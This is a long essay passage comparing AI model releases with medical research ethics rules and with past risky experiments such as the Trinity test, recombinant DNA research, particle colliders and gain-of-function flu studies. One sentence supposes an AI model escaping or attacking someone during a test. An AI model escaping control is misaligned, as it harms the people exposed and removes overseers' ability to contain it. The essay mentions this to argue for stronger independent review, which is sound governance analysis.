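The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 and last revised it in October 2024. The declaration requires an independent committee to approve each study in advance. The importance of the study must outweigh the risks to participants, and the search for knowledge may never take precedence over their rights. Under the 2024 version, researchers should also involve the communities they study, and the principles still apply in a public health emergency.

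Researchers at Tuskegee, in the United States, left poor Black men with syphilis untreated long after a cure was available. Congress responded by setting up a commission, which published the Belmont Report in 1979. *Read the Belmont Report*, the text provided by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), bases three separate requirements on three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires an assessment of risks and benefits, and justice requires a fair choice of subjects. Benefits to society can sometimes justify the risk by themselves, but only "so long as the subjects' rights have been protected". The commission also recognised that reviewers can rarely put numbers on the risks, so ethics committees have decades of practice at making decisions without numerical probabilities.

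### What an ethics committee checks

The Common Rule, which many US agencies share, turns these principles into a procedure. *Protection of Human Subjects* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021) requires an ethics committee, or institutional review board (IRB), to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest may not take part in the review.

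Suppose a university wants to test a new sleeping pill on 200 people. A review committee first asks whether the researchers have minimised the risk, for instance by using blood samples that patients are giving anyway. It then asks whether the remaining risk is reasonable given any benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge the trial may produce. The choice of subjects must be fair, so the researchers can't recruit only from a homeless shelter because its residents are easy to find. The researchers must seek and document each person's consent and, where appropriate, plan how to monitor safety and protect privacy. People vulnerable to pressure need extra safeguards.

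A study must meet all of these requirements. Researchers can't expose even eager volunteers to unreasonable risks, and they must ask participants' permission even when a drug looks very promising. Research ethics normally allows only one of the four combinations in the first section's table, the one with both benefit and permission.

The two requirements affect each other a little. When a study could seriously harm people, the Belmont Report tells committees to look for a likely benefit to the subject or, in rare cases, especially clear signs that participation is voluntary. Because the procedure may not be fully understood, the report also suggests telling subjects whatever a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know. People can therefore consent to an unknown risk, as long as researchers are open about what they don't know.

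A majority of the committee members present must vote for the study. University officials can block a study that the committee has approved, but they can't approve one that it has rejected. The committee can also suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm.

### Equipoise and when to stop

In a randomised trial, chance decides which treatment each patient gets. This is awkward for a doctor who suspects that one of the treatments is better. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, pointed out that if the evidence had to be perfectly balanced, the first pair of patients could upset the balance and end the trial. He proposed requiring **clinical equipoise** instead, which is honest disagreement among experts about which treatment is better. Under this standard, a doctor may enrol patients even if she strongly prefers one treatment and would want it for her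 own family, as long as she recognises that competent colleagues disagree.

Experts disagree about whether AI releases are a good idea, but Freedman also requires a trial to have a reasonable prospect of settling the disagreement. A release that affects everyone leaves no comparison group, and if the pessimists are right, no one will survive to learn the result. Equipoise also doesn't replace consent. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* calls equipoise necessary but not sufficient for a trial.

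Some ethicists think requiring equipoise is a mistake even in medicine. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody argue that researchers don't owe participants the same duty of care that doctors owe patients. Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, would keep the requirement for conventional late-stage trials. They find it harder to apply to newer cancer trials that add treatments as they go and can run for years, because the standard treatment may change during the trial. An AI developer that replaces its models every few months would have a similar problem.

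Deciding when to stop a trial is partly a matter of statistics. Researchers commonly treat a difference as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If they check the results five times and stop at the first such difference, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. The O'Brien–Fleming rule avoids this by demanding stronger evidence early on. At check *k* out of *K*, the difference must exceed

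*c* √(*K*/*k*)

standard errors, where *c* is about 2.04 for five checks. The first check therefore requires 4.6 standard errors, which chance would produce about once in 200,000 trials, while the last requires only 2.04. Researchers usually accept weaker evidence for stopping if the new treatment seems to be doing harm.

Someone independent of the researchers should check the results during a trial. According to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a data monitoring committee is a team of experts that regularly reviews the results and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires one only for emergency research without consent, but its draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), describes when else a committee would be useful.

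Developers could copy this for harms that build up gradually, such as scams or bad medical advice. They could decide in advance which results would make them withdraw a model, and let outsiders watch for those results. This would help little with the hypothetical release in the earlier sections, which either kills everyone within days or harms nobody, because there would be no interim results to review.

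### When researchers cannot ask

People with severe injuries often can't consent. *Research Without Consent* (2003) describes a moratorium that nearly shut down American resuscitation research for almost four years. The FDA ended it with *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II* (1996), which created what the agency called a "narrow exception" to informed consent.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* sets conditions for enrolling patients without their consent. Patients' lives must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the new treatment must offer the patients a prospect of direct benefit. Their medical condition must leave them unable to consent, and researchers must have no time to reach a legal representative and no way to identify the patients beforehand. Researchers must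 consult representatives of the communities from which the patients will come, publicise the risks and set up an independent monitoring committee. They must also try, if feasible, to give a relative the chance to object.

Bostrom's argument that everyone is already dying might, at a stretch, meet the first condition. But the exception wouldn't apply, because most adults can be asked for their consent.

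The first trial under the new rule tested a blood substitute on patients in shock from heavy bleeding. *Diaspirin cross-linked hemoglobin (DCLHb) in the treatment of severe traumatic hemorrhagic shock* (Sloan, Koenigsberg and colleagues, 1999) reported that 24 of the 52 patients who received it died within 28 days, compared with 8 of the 46 who received saline. If the treated patients had died at the same rate as the saline group, about 15 more of them would have lived. The trial ended early, after researchers had enrolled 112 people. The treatment had seemed promising enough to justify skipping consent, but it may have killed people, which is a good reason to require independent monitoring as well.

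A later trial tested PolyHeme, another blood substitute. Ambulance crews gave it to bleeding patients, and hospital staff continued it for up to 12 hours. Critics objected that hospitals have real blood, so patients who reached one no longer lacked a satisfactory treatment. The Pink Sheet reported that the FDA and 32 hospital review boards had approved the trial, and that it had passed four interim checks. Senator Charles Grassley was still outraged that the public had to opt out of a "mass experiment". The trial remained controversial despite the review boards' approval, perhaps because none of the approvals came from the people at risk. The preliminary results were disappointing, according to *Waiver of Consent in Medical Procedure Research* (Stonecipher, 2007).

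*Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers consulted the community before comparing two common sedatives in 2,365 patients who needed an emergency breathing tube. They surveyed 789 people in hospital waiting rooms, held nine town halls and nine smaller discussion groups, and ran advertisements that people viewed more than 1.2 million times. Anyone who objected could get an opt-out bracelet. Comments from the people they consulted led the researchers to change their documents and how they trained staff to approach families.

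About 92% of the people surveyed either agreed with running the trial without consent or were indifferent, but the trial added little or no risk beyond that of ordinary care. *Alternative models of consent in out-of-hospital transfusion trials* summarises a survey of 1,000 Canadians about emergency trauma research. Only 40% found alternatives to the usual consent acceptable outright, while 36% said it depended on factors such as the risk and 23% were opposed.

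Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* describes the consultation as the community, in essence, giving consent. That description is generous, because the rule doesn't require a vote and leaves the decision to the ethics committee. Similarly, a developer that holds town halls before a release has consulted people without obtaining their permission.

The closest medical equivalent to an AI release may be the cluster trial, in which researchers assign whole hospitals or villages to different treatments. If they add something to a village's only well, residents can't easily decline. Ethics committees can waive consent when asking everyone is impracticable, but *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* (Largent, Joffe and colleagues, 2024) explains that the study must also involve no more than minimal risk and must not violate participants' rights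 and welfare. Under the Common Rule, minimal risk is no greater than the risks of daily life or a routine examination. An AI developer can fairly say that it can't ask eight billion people for consent, but in medicine that would justify a waiver only if the risk were minimal.

### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers. In March 2020, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* proposed testing COVID-19 vaccines this way, ideally with volunteers aged 20 to 45 who lived where they might well catch the virus anyway. Choosing people who already face that risk reduces the danger that the trial adds. This resembles an AI developer's argument that a system adds little marginal risk, except that the trial's volunteers would also have agreed to take part.

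The British government's vaccine task force commissioned a challenge programme in early 2020, according to *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) reports that the first volunteers received the virus in March 2021. By then Britain had been vaccinating the public for three months, so the trial came too late to speed up the first vaccines.

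A specially convened ethics committee approved the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge trial, and every volunteer gave written consent (*Pre-existing and early cellular immune factors correlate with functionally complete protection*). The researchers had also consulted the public and followed a World Health Organization ethical framework, according to Chiu and Hampshire (2025) in *Response to comment about article 'changes in memory and cognition'*. Of the 34 people who received the virus, 18 developed a sustained infection and none became seriously unwell (*Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection*). Even in this small, closely supervised trial, infected volunteers did slightly worse on cognitive tests than uninfected ones for up to a year, although none reported lasting cognitive symptoms (*Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human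 challenge study*).

A common worry was that challenge trials would attract people who were reckless or needed the money. *Characterizing altruistic motivation in potential volunteers for SARS-CoV-2 challenge trials* surveyed people who had expressed interest and found that they were consistently altruistic, with no special sign of poor risk perception or economic vulnerability.

Volunteers could still infect somebody else. They therefore stayed in quarantine for at least 14 days and went home only after swabs on two consecutive days showed no virus. The researchers didn't treat the volunteers' consent as covering their families and neighbours. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill are in the neighbours' position, and a public release has no quarantine. (Research on dangerous pathogens has the same problem on a larger scale.)

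| Exception or special case | What happens to consent | Limit on the risk | Why a catastrophic AI risk doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency research | Consultation, publicity and monitoring replace it | Reasonable for patients whose lives are already in danger | Most people can answer |
| Cluster trial with a waiver | The committee waives it | Minimal | The risk is far above minimal |
| Challenge trial | Every volunteer gives it | Low, through screening and close supervision | Most of the people at risk haven't volunteered |

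### What the rules cost

Critics say the system kills people by delaying useful research. Simon Whitney, a doctor and lawyer, argues that American consent requirements slowed recruitment for ISIS-2, a large trial of heart attack treatments in the 1980s, and that the delay led to thousands of deaths. The trial found that aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase together reduced deaths over five weeks from 13.2% to 8.0%. At those rates, giving both treatments to 100,000 patients would prevent about 5,200 deaths. The number of deaths caused by the delay is less certain, because it depends on how quickly doctors would have changed their practice if the results had come sooner.

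Some of the rules' effects are hard to defend. In 2007 a US government office objected to a project in Michigan hospitals that used a checklist of steps, such as handwashing, to prevent infections from catheters. Infections had fallen by up to two-thirds. The hospitals could have used the checklist without review, but because they were also studying the results, the office said the project was research and needed proper approval. The office dropped its objection a few months later.

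Consulting communities is expensive too. Lewis and colleagues report that in the sedative trial it took an average of 139 hours of staff time and about $18,800 per site. That is only about $50 per patient, excluding the coordinating centre's costs, but smaller trials have fewer patients to spread the cost over. Researchers registered only 41 randomised trials under the emergency exception in its first 20 years.

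Challenge trials show how much delay could matter. *Exploring the ethics of tuberculosis human challenge models* (Rohrig, Morrison and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a tuberculosis challenge trial would save between 26,400 and 1.1 million lives over ten years, assuming it has a 10% to 50% chance of bringing a better vaccine into near-universal use three to five years earlier. The highest estimate is about 40 times the lowest, and one of the researchers works for 1Day Sooner, which campaigns for challenge trials. Even at the lowest estimate, though, many people would die because of a delay.

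Drug approval attracts the same complaint. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol then turned out to cause serious damage to the eyes and abdomen, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use. Wardell was right that drugs of this type prevent deaths, but American patients were lucky that the FDA hadn't approved practolol. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide in the early 1960s, before doctors realised that it was causing severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere.

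The critics are most convincing about studies that add almost no risk, such as a handwashing checklist or a comparison of two familiar sedatives. Such studies are a good reason to match the amount of review to the risk, but they don't support light review of something that could kill everyone.

### Selling a product as an experiment

One objection to applying these requirements to AI is that selling a product isn't research, which is mostly right legally. The Common Rule covers research that a US agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, and defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A company that releases a chatbot to make money usually isn't covered.

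A 2012 Facebook experiment shows how large the gap is. The company altered the news feeds of almost 690,000 users, without telling them, to see whether other people's emotions affected their own. Cornell University's review board decided it didn't need to review the study because Cornell's researchers had worked only with results Facebook had already collected. When the experiment became public in 2014, the journal that published it expressed concern but noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

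The moral objection is weaker than the legal one. *Ethical considerations in conducting surgical research in severe complicated intra-abdominal sepsis* mentions the irony that doctors can use an unvalidated treatment without the consent they would need to test it. *Blood substitute study raises consent questions* reports a similar argument, that emergency patients may be safer in a supervised trial than with doctors who try new therapies on their own. If only research needs permission, an AI developer can avoid asking for it by studying its releases less, which would make everyone less safe.

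The Belmont Report partly anticipates this. It says that a new procedure doesn't count as research just because it is experimental, but that doctors should subject radically new ones to formal research at an early stage. However, the commission declined to set policy on "social experimentation" and left the subject to a successor.

The philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel argues that society can't know all the effects of a new technology before using it, so introducing one is a kind of experiment, whatever the seller intends. In 2016 he listed 16 conditions for doing this responsibly. Among them, there should be no other reasonable way to get the knowledge, and those in charge should monitor the effects, contain the risks, scale up gradually and be willing to stop. People should know about the experiment, have influence over it and be able to withdraw. Hazards and benefits should be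 fairly distributed, and harm should be reversible, or else someone should compensate the victims. He asks for approval by democratically legitimised bodies instead of everyone's individual consent.

A careful developer could meet many of the conditions about learning, at least for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers. But nobody can withdraw from the risk of extinction or receive compensation for it, and a company can't give itself democratic approval. Because there are 16 conditions, developers may also advertise the ones they meet and say less about the others.

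It is sensible to adjust the requirements to the risk, as medical research does. Most new apps would then need little or no review, while a system whose own developer says it could cause a catastrophe would need extensive review. This would address the objection that, by this standard, a parliament should have voted on the smartphone.

### What the committee may not count

Even if AI releases counted as research, the Common Rule would be badly suited to judging them. Under the rule, committees should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the research risks they are responsible for. The Justice Department's version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations, includes the same instruction.

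The instruction is reasonably meant to stop committees from censoring research. The regulation's example is research that might influence public policy. Without the instruction, a committee could block a study of drug laws because it disliked the likely reforms. But the instruction creates an imbalance, because the committee may still count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour. If a laboratory's experiment might reveal how to build a superintelligence, the committee could count the value of knowing how but would have to ignore the danger that somebody then builds one.

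A model escaping or attacking someone during a test would be a direct risk of the research, so the instruction wouldn't exclude it. However, the approval criteria still refer mainly to "risks to subjects", and most of the potential victims would not be subjects. A committee could approve an experiment because the 20 people in the laboratory had consented, even if the other people at risk had not.

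Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review to fill part of this gap. Researchers who apply for certain grants, initially for AI projects, must describe the risks to society and how they will reduce them. They don't get the money until a panel has finished its review. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and 58% of the researchers who answered a survey said it had influenced their project's design. This is encouraging, but the researchers were assessing their own projects. The panel's power also comes from controlling a grant, which a frontier developer doesn't need.

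A review board for such a company would need some other source of power. The most useful provision to copy from the Common Rule is probably the one that prevents officials from overruling a board's rejection. The board would also need members who don't own shares in the company, and authority over internal deployment, since testing and internal use can be dangerous too.

It would matter who chose the board, because a developer that chose its own could shop around for approval. In 2009 US government investigators invented a medical device, a gel for surgeons to pour into patients' abdomens, and submitted a fake study of it to three commercial review boards. Two rejected the study and one approved it. The emergency research rule partly addresses shopping around. If a board rejects a trial under the rule, the sponsor must promptly tell the FDA and any other board that it asks to review the same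 trial or a similar one. AI developers could accept the same duty.

Medical researchers normally need approval from an ethics committee and then consent from each participant, any of whom can refuse. Even an excellent board would provide only the approval.

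## Earlier decisions that put everyone at risk

The rules of medical research mostly protect the people who take part in an experiment. But physicists and biologists have run experiments that, on some theories, could have killed people who weren't involved. For four of these experiments, we have good records of what the scientists hoped to gain, how they estimated the danger and who could have stopped them.

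### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues that an atomic bomb might heat the air so much that its nitrogen nuclei would fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to set off more fusion, the reaction would spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, later the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, discussed this with Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. They concluded that only further experiments could rule out such a reaction, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024).

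Hans Bethe, the head of theory at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was very low. But he had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and nobody had made any by the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, when the project exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert.

The best-known calculation dates from August 1946, a year after the test, although Häggström describes it as coming before. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy fusion would produce with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. Even under pessimistic assumptions, such as a very high chance that colliding nuclei would react, the air always lost energy faster than it gained it, so the reaction would die out. But they ended by mentioning a "distant probability" that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself. They called further work "highly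 desirable" because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) cites a 1959 interview in which Compton reportedly said that he would have called off the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. A three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive in 1945, about 2.3 billion people, amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

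Kent, a physicist, can't see how any calculation could have produced such a number. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent infers that Compton still thought a risk of about that size was the most one should accept to build the bomb. The interview appeared in a popular magazine, and apparently none of its readers objected.

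The benefit was a weapon that might win the war. The Allies had started the project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany surrendered two months before the Trinity test, but the project and the war with Japan continued. Because the project was secret, nobody outside a small part of the government could object.

In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, measured the reaction and found that nitrogen fuses even less readily than Konopinski and his colleagues had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the measurement mattered. The bomb's designers had been right that it would not ignite the atmosphere, but they were wrong about the force of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb tested in 1954. They expected it to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. It exploded with the force of 15 million, because they had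 assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Both calculations came from much the same community of physicists, and an outsider would have had no easy way to tell which one to trust.

### The citizens of Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. They hoped it would lead to new medicines and a better understanding of disease. They also worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from, say, a cancer virus might escape and spread. Nobody could quantify the danger. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off the most worrying experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

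In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter laboratory precautions for riskier experiments, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines for the research it funded.

Asilomar deserves some of its good reputation, since scientists rarely stop their own work before anyone is harmed. But nearly everyone who set the terms wanted the research to go ahead. The organisers also limited the discussion to safety, leaving out biological weapons and the question of whether people should alter genes at all.

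In Cambridge, Massachusetts, people outside the profession decided. Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory for the work, and the city council held two packed hearings in the summer of 1976. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the council then voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments needing either of the two strictest of the four containment levels. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

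The council also asked the city manager to set up a review board. Some people wanted a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he rejected this in a letter as likely to create antagonism (City of Cambridge, 1976). He chose only lay residents. According to Cambridge Day, they included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician, and none had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, like a jury.

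The board unanimously recommended letting the research proceed in laboratories with the second-strictest level of containment. It accepted the federal guidelines but added its own conditions. The resulting city rules required safety training for laboratory workers and gave technicians a place on the universities' biohazard committees. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists who disagreed about the research, both told The Harvard Crimson that they were impressed with the board's work. The council adopted the recommendations in February 1977, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

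This case came closer to collective consent than the other three. The board's members had no career at stake, and the council they advised could have refused. The process took about seven months, and less dangerous experiments could continue in the meantime. The case is good evidence that ordinary people can judge a technical risk and will sometimes accept one.

However, it doesn't show that they judged correctly. Cambridge Day says that the scientists in favour had the more polished argument, which isn't always the better one. In addition, the board's task was to advise on whether the research might harm the city's residents, but an escaped bacterium could have spread beyond the city. People in the next town had no vote, even though Harvard's biologists could have moved their experiments there.

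No known epidemic has come from this kind of gene splicing, and the NIH soon began to relax its guidelines. Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the moratorium evidently didn't drive the industry away.

### Colliders and comfortable margins

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory smashes gold nuclei together to recreate the conditions just after the Big Bang. The only benefit its builders could promise was knowledge. In 1999, readers of Scientific American asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it couldn't, but that it might conceivably make "strangelets", small lumps of a hypothetical kind of matter. In the worst case, a strangelet would convert everything it touched into the same matter, until the whole Earth was a ball about 100 metres across. Wilczek called this implausible,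 but journalists still asked about it.

Johnson (2016), a legal scholar, describes the response in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek and Robert Jaffe, to write a safety report. Jaffe told a student newspaper that the question was absurd, but that ignoring it would have damaged the laboratory's reputation.

The physicists' main argument was theoretical. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised report by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions that would all have to hold for a disaster and gives reasons to doubt each one. For example, a dangerous strangelet would need a negative charge, and theory strongly favours a positive one. The physicists also argued from experience. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, and some of those collisions resemble RHIC's. If those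 collisions produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon would not have survived.

A separate group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, argued that a strangelet drifting into a star would make it explode, and that astronomers don't see enough exploding stars for this to be common. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), Dar, De Rújula and Heinz concluded that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

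Kent accepted that physicists generally found the theory convincing, but he objected to what both groups had said about the evidence from the Moon and stars. That evidence can only put an upper limit on the risk. The true risk may well be zero, but the limit is reassuring by itself only if people would be willing to run a risk that large.

| Argument | Highest risk it allows over RHIC's ten years | Expected deaths at that risk, among 6 billion people |
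|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven report, first version, on its most cautious assumptions | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Brookhaven report, revised | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| CERN group, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |

The first Brookhaven report described a limit of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the Brookhaven team recalculated the limit, removed the word "comfortable" and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. The CERN group had claimed that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years, but its limit was consistent with the collider probably destroying the Earth within that time.

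Kent doubted that any politician would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. He also compared the limits with British rules on nuclear waste, which cap the yearly risk of killing a handful of people at about one in a million. Applied to the whole human population, the same standard would allow a yearly risk of no more than about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>. Kent recognised that this may be impossibly strict, but he still thought it worth finding out how far a delay and some more research could reduce the limits.

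Some people involved in policy at the two laboratories proposed a test that was easier to pass, under which a risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of an asteroid wiping everyone out. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that many more die of natural causes. The argument from marginal risk in AI is similar, except that the other danger comes from competitors instead of asteroids. It is somewhat stronger if a company's restraint would make no difference, but it still doesn't show why the competitors are entitled to impose the risk.

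Kent's most useful criticism was about procedure. The people running the experiment had picked the physicists, who then judged what was acceptable after seeing their own results. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never asked for a new authorisation after the authors withdrew their reassuring words, and in April 2003 its website still sent readers to the original report. Kent wanted institutions to agree on an acceptable limit in advance and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment.

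### A judge does the sums, and other judges decline to

Richard Posner, an American appeal judge and a leading advocate of economic reasoning in law, applied cost-benefit analysis to the RHIC particle collider in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He valued the loss of humanity at $600 trillion, or about $100,000 for each person then alive, far below the millions that US agencies use for a single life. He supposed that the collider had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing such a disaster each year. That made the expected loss $60 million a year, enough to make the collider a bad investment given his rough guesses about its costs and benefits.

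Posner's approach makes the assumptions easy to see, but they have to come from elsewhere. The expected loss would be $1.2 million a year at the CERN group's limit and $600 million a year at the revised Brookhaven limit. The value of future discoveries is not much easier to estimate than the risk.

CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which started up in 2008, revived the worry about black holes. Wilczek had said a collider couldn't make them, but this later seemed possible under some versions of string theory. Physicists answered that tiny black holes should evaporate, and that even if they didn't, the survival of very dense stars showed they were harmless. The reasons had changed, but the conclusion was still that the collider was safe. That might mean the conclusion was very well supported, or that nobody was prepared to reach a different one.

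Opponents sued in several places. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, followed the lawsuits:

- A Swiss court dismissed one because treaties make CERN immune from legal action in Switzerland.
- German courts refused to make their government oppose the collider within CERN. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected a final complaint in 2010.
- The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in a short email that gave no reasons.
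- In Hawaii, Judge Helen Gillmor ruled in 2008 that the United States' part in the project was too small to give her jurisdiction. An appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2010.

Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that it belonged in the political process. None of these courts decided whether the collider was safe.

American judges can sometimes stop an activity because it is too dangerous. In 1946 an appeal court ruled against a Kentucky coal mine that was removing underground pillars and might have caused a landslide onto a railway. The judges accepted that a disaster was unlikely, but wrote that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that principle would also have stopped the trains, since running them puts lives at some risk.

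Johnson shows why neither this rule nor Posner's arithmetic helps much with the end of the world. If the loss would be infinite, the expected loss is zero when there is no risk, but infinite when the risk is even one in a trillion. CERN's experts had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which a judge could read as either zero or a tiny risk. A judge also can't check the physics, so Johnson suggests that courts examine the scientists instead, asking whether their theories are likely to change, whether their work may contain mistakes, and whether loyalty or self-interest could have affected their judgement. A court could ask the same questions about an AI developer without understanding how its models work.

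He later found a wider gap in American law, which largely leaves government agencies to judge the risks of their own experiments. The main statute for suing them over accidents offers only damages afterwards. Regulators may act against a private company over a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but the Department of Energy could start RHIC based on a report that allowed for a far higher chance of killing everyone.

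### Making influenza more contagious

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The researchers said their work would help health officials spot dangerous mutations in wild viruses and prepare vaccines.

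The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed the papers after the teams had already made the viruses. Its advice could affect who learned how to make them, but it was too late to ask whether anyone should. In December 2011 the board advised the teams to leave out important details, but it changed its mind three months later, and journals published both papers. Flu researchers agreed to pause similar experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year.

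The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani argued in 2014 that such experiments broke the Nuremberg Code's requirements that the benefits justify the risk and that no safer method could provide them. The experiments had no human subjects, but an accident could infect people anywhere. They thought safer alternatives included comparing existing strains and working on vaccines that protect against many kinds of flu.

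They also estimated the risk. Records from American high-security laboratories suggested about two accidental infections for every 1,000 years of one laboratory's work. For ten laboratories over ten years, the chance of at least one infection is

1 − 0.998<sup>100</sup> ≈ 18%.

Most such infections would probably not spread further. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby later estimated a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. Fouchier, defending his own laboratory and its extra precautions, calculated that an accident there would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. Their estimates differed by a factor of at least three million, even though both sides could consult decades of accident records. AI developers have no comparable records for the disasters that worry them most.

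In October 2014, after mishaps with anthrax, flu and smallpox at US government laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The NIH then commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits. The study mostly compared experiments with one another because the data were too poor to estimate absolute probabilities reliably.

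It also commissioned an ethical analysis for the advisory board from the philosopher Michael Selgelid. He proposed several principles, including that the expected benefits should be proportionate to the risks, that researchers should reduce the risks as far as they reasonably can, and that the benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. He also proposed that policy should reflect the public's values, including its attitude to risk, and that governments should consult other countries because a pandemic would reach them too. Selgelid treated each principle as a matter of degree, so an experiment becomes more acceptable the more fully it satisfies all of them.

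Selgelid's principles combine net benefit and procedural legitimacy more sensibly than a simple pass or fail on either. But they include no way to weigh one against the other, so a committee can let an impressive benefit make up for a missing public mandate.

The Department of Health and Human Services lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the most dangerous proposals. Reviewers had to find that the benefits justified the risks, that no safer method would work as well, and that the work was ethically justifiable. But the department kept the reviewers' names and discussions private. The review covered only research the department was considering funding, and few projects went through it.

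In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy, to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before that date, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. That summer the NIH suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis. The deadline passed in September without a replacement. These reversals were due more to accidents and elections than to any new estimate of the risk. American officials made all of these decisions, although most of the people a pandemic would kill live outside the United States.

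### What a lucky escape can prove

Shortly before the LHC opened, the CERN physicist John Ellis told colleagues that the best way to end the argument was to get the machine working, because within a few weeks everyone would know that the safety report was right. Johnson points out that a few weeks of operation couldn't show this, because in the disaster scenarios a black hole could grow inside the Earth for years before anybody noticed. The collider broke down within weeks of opening, when a faulty electrical connection released enough helium to tear part of the machine from its anchors in the floor.

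Even an immediate good outcome is weak evidence about a small risk. Suppose that before Trinity somebody had thought the risk was equally likely to be zero or 10%. At a 10% risk, the test would have gone well nine times out of ten, so afterwards this person should still give a 47% probability to the risk having been 10%. A selection effect also weakens the evidence, since nobody would be left to look back on a test that had destroyed the world. The physics, including the later measurements at Oak Ridge, shows that Trinity was safe.

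A safety record is more informative about smaller accidents, because people survive to count them. In 1977 a flu strain almost identical to one from the early 1950s reappeared and spread around the world, probably from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. This shows that one of the steps towards an engineered pandemic can happen, but not how likely such a pandemic is.

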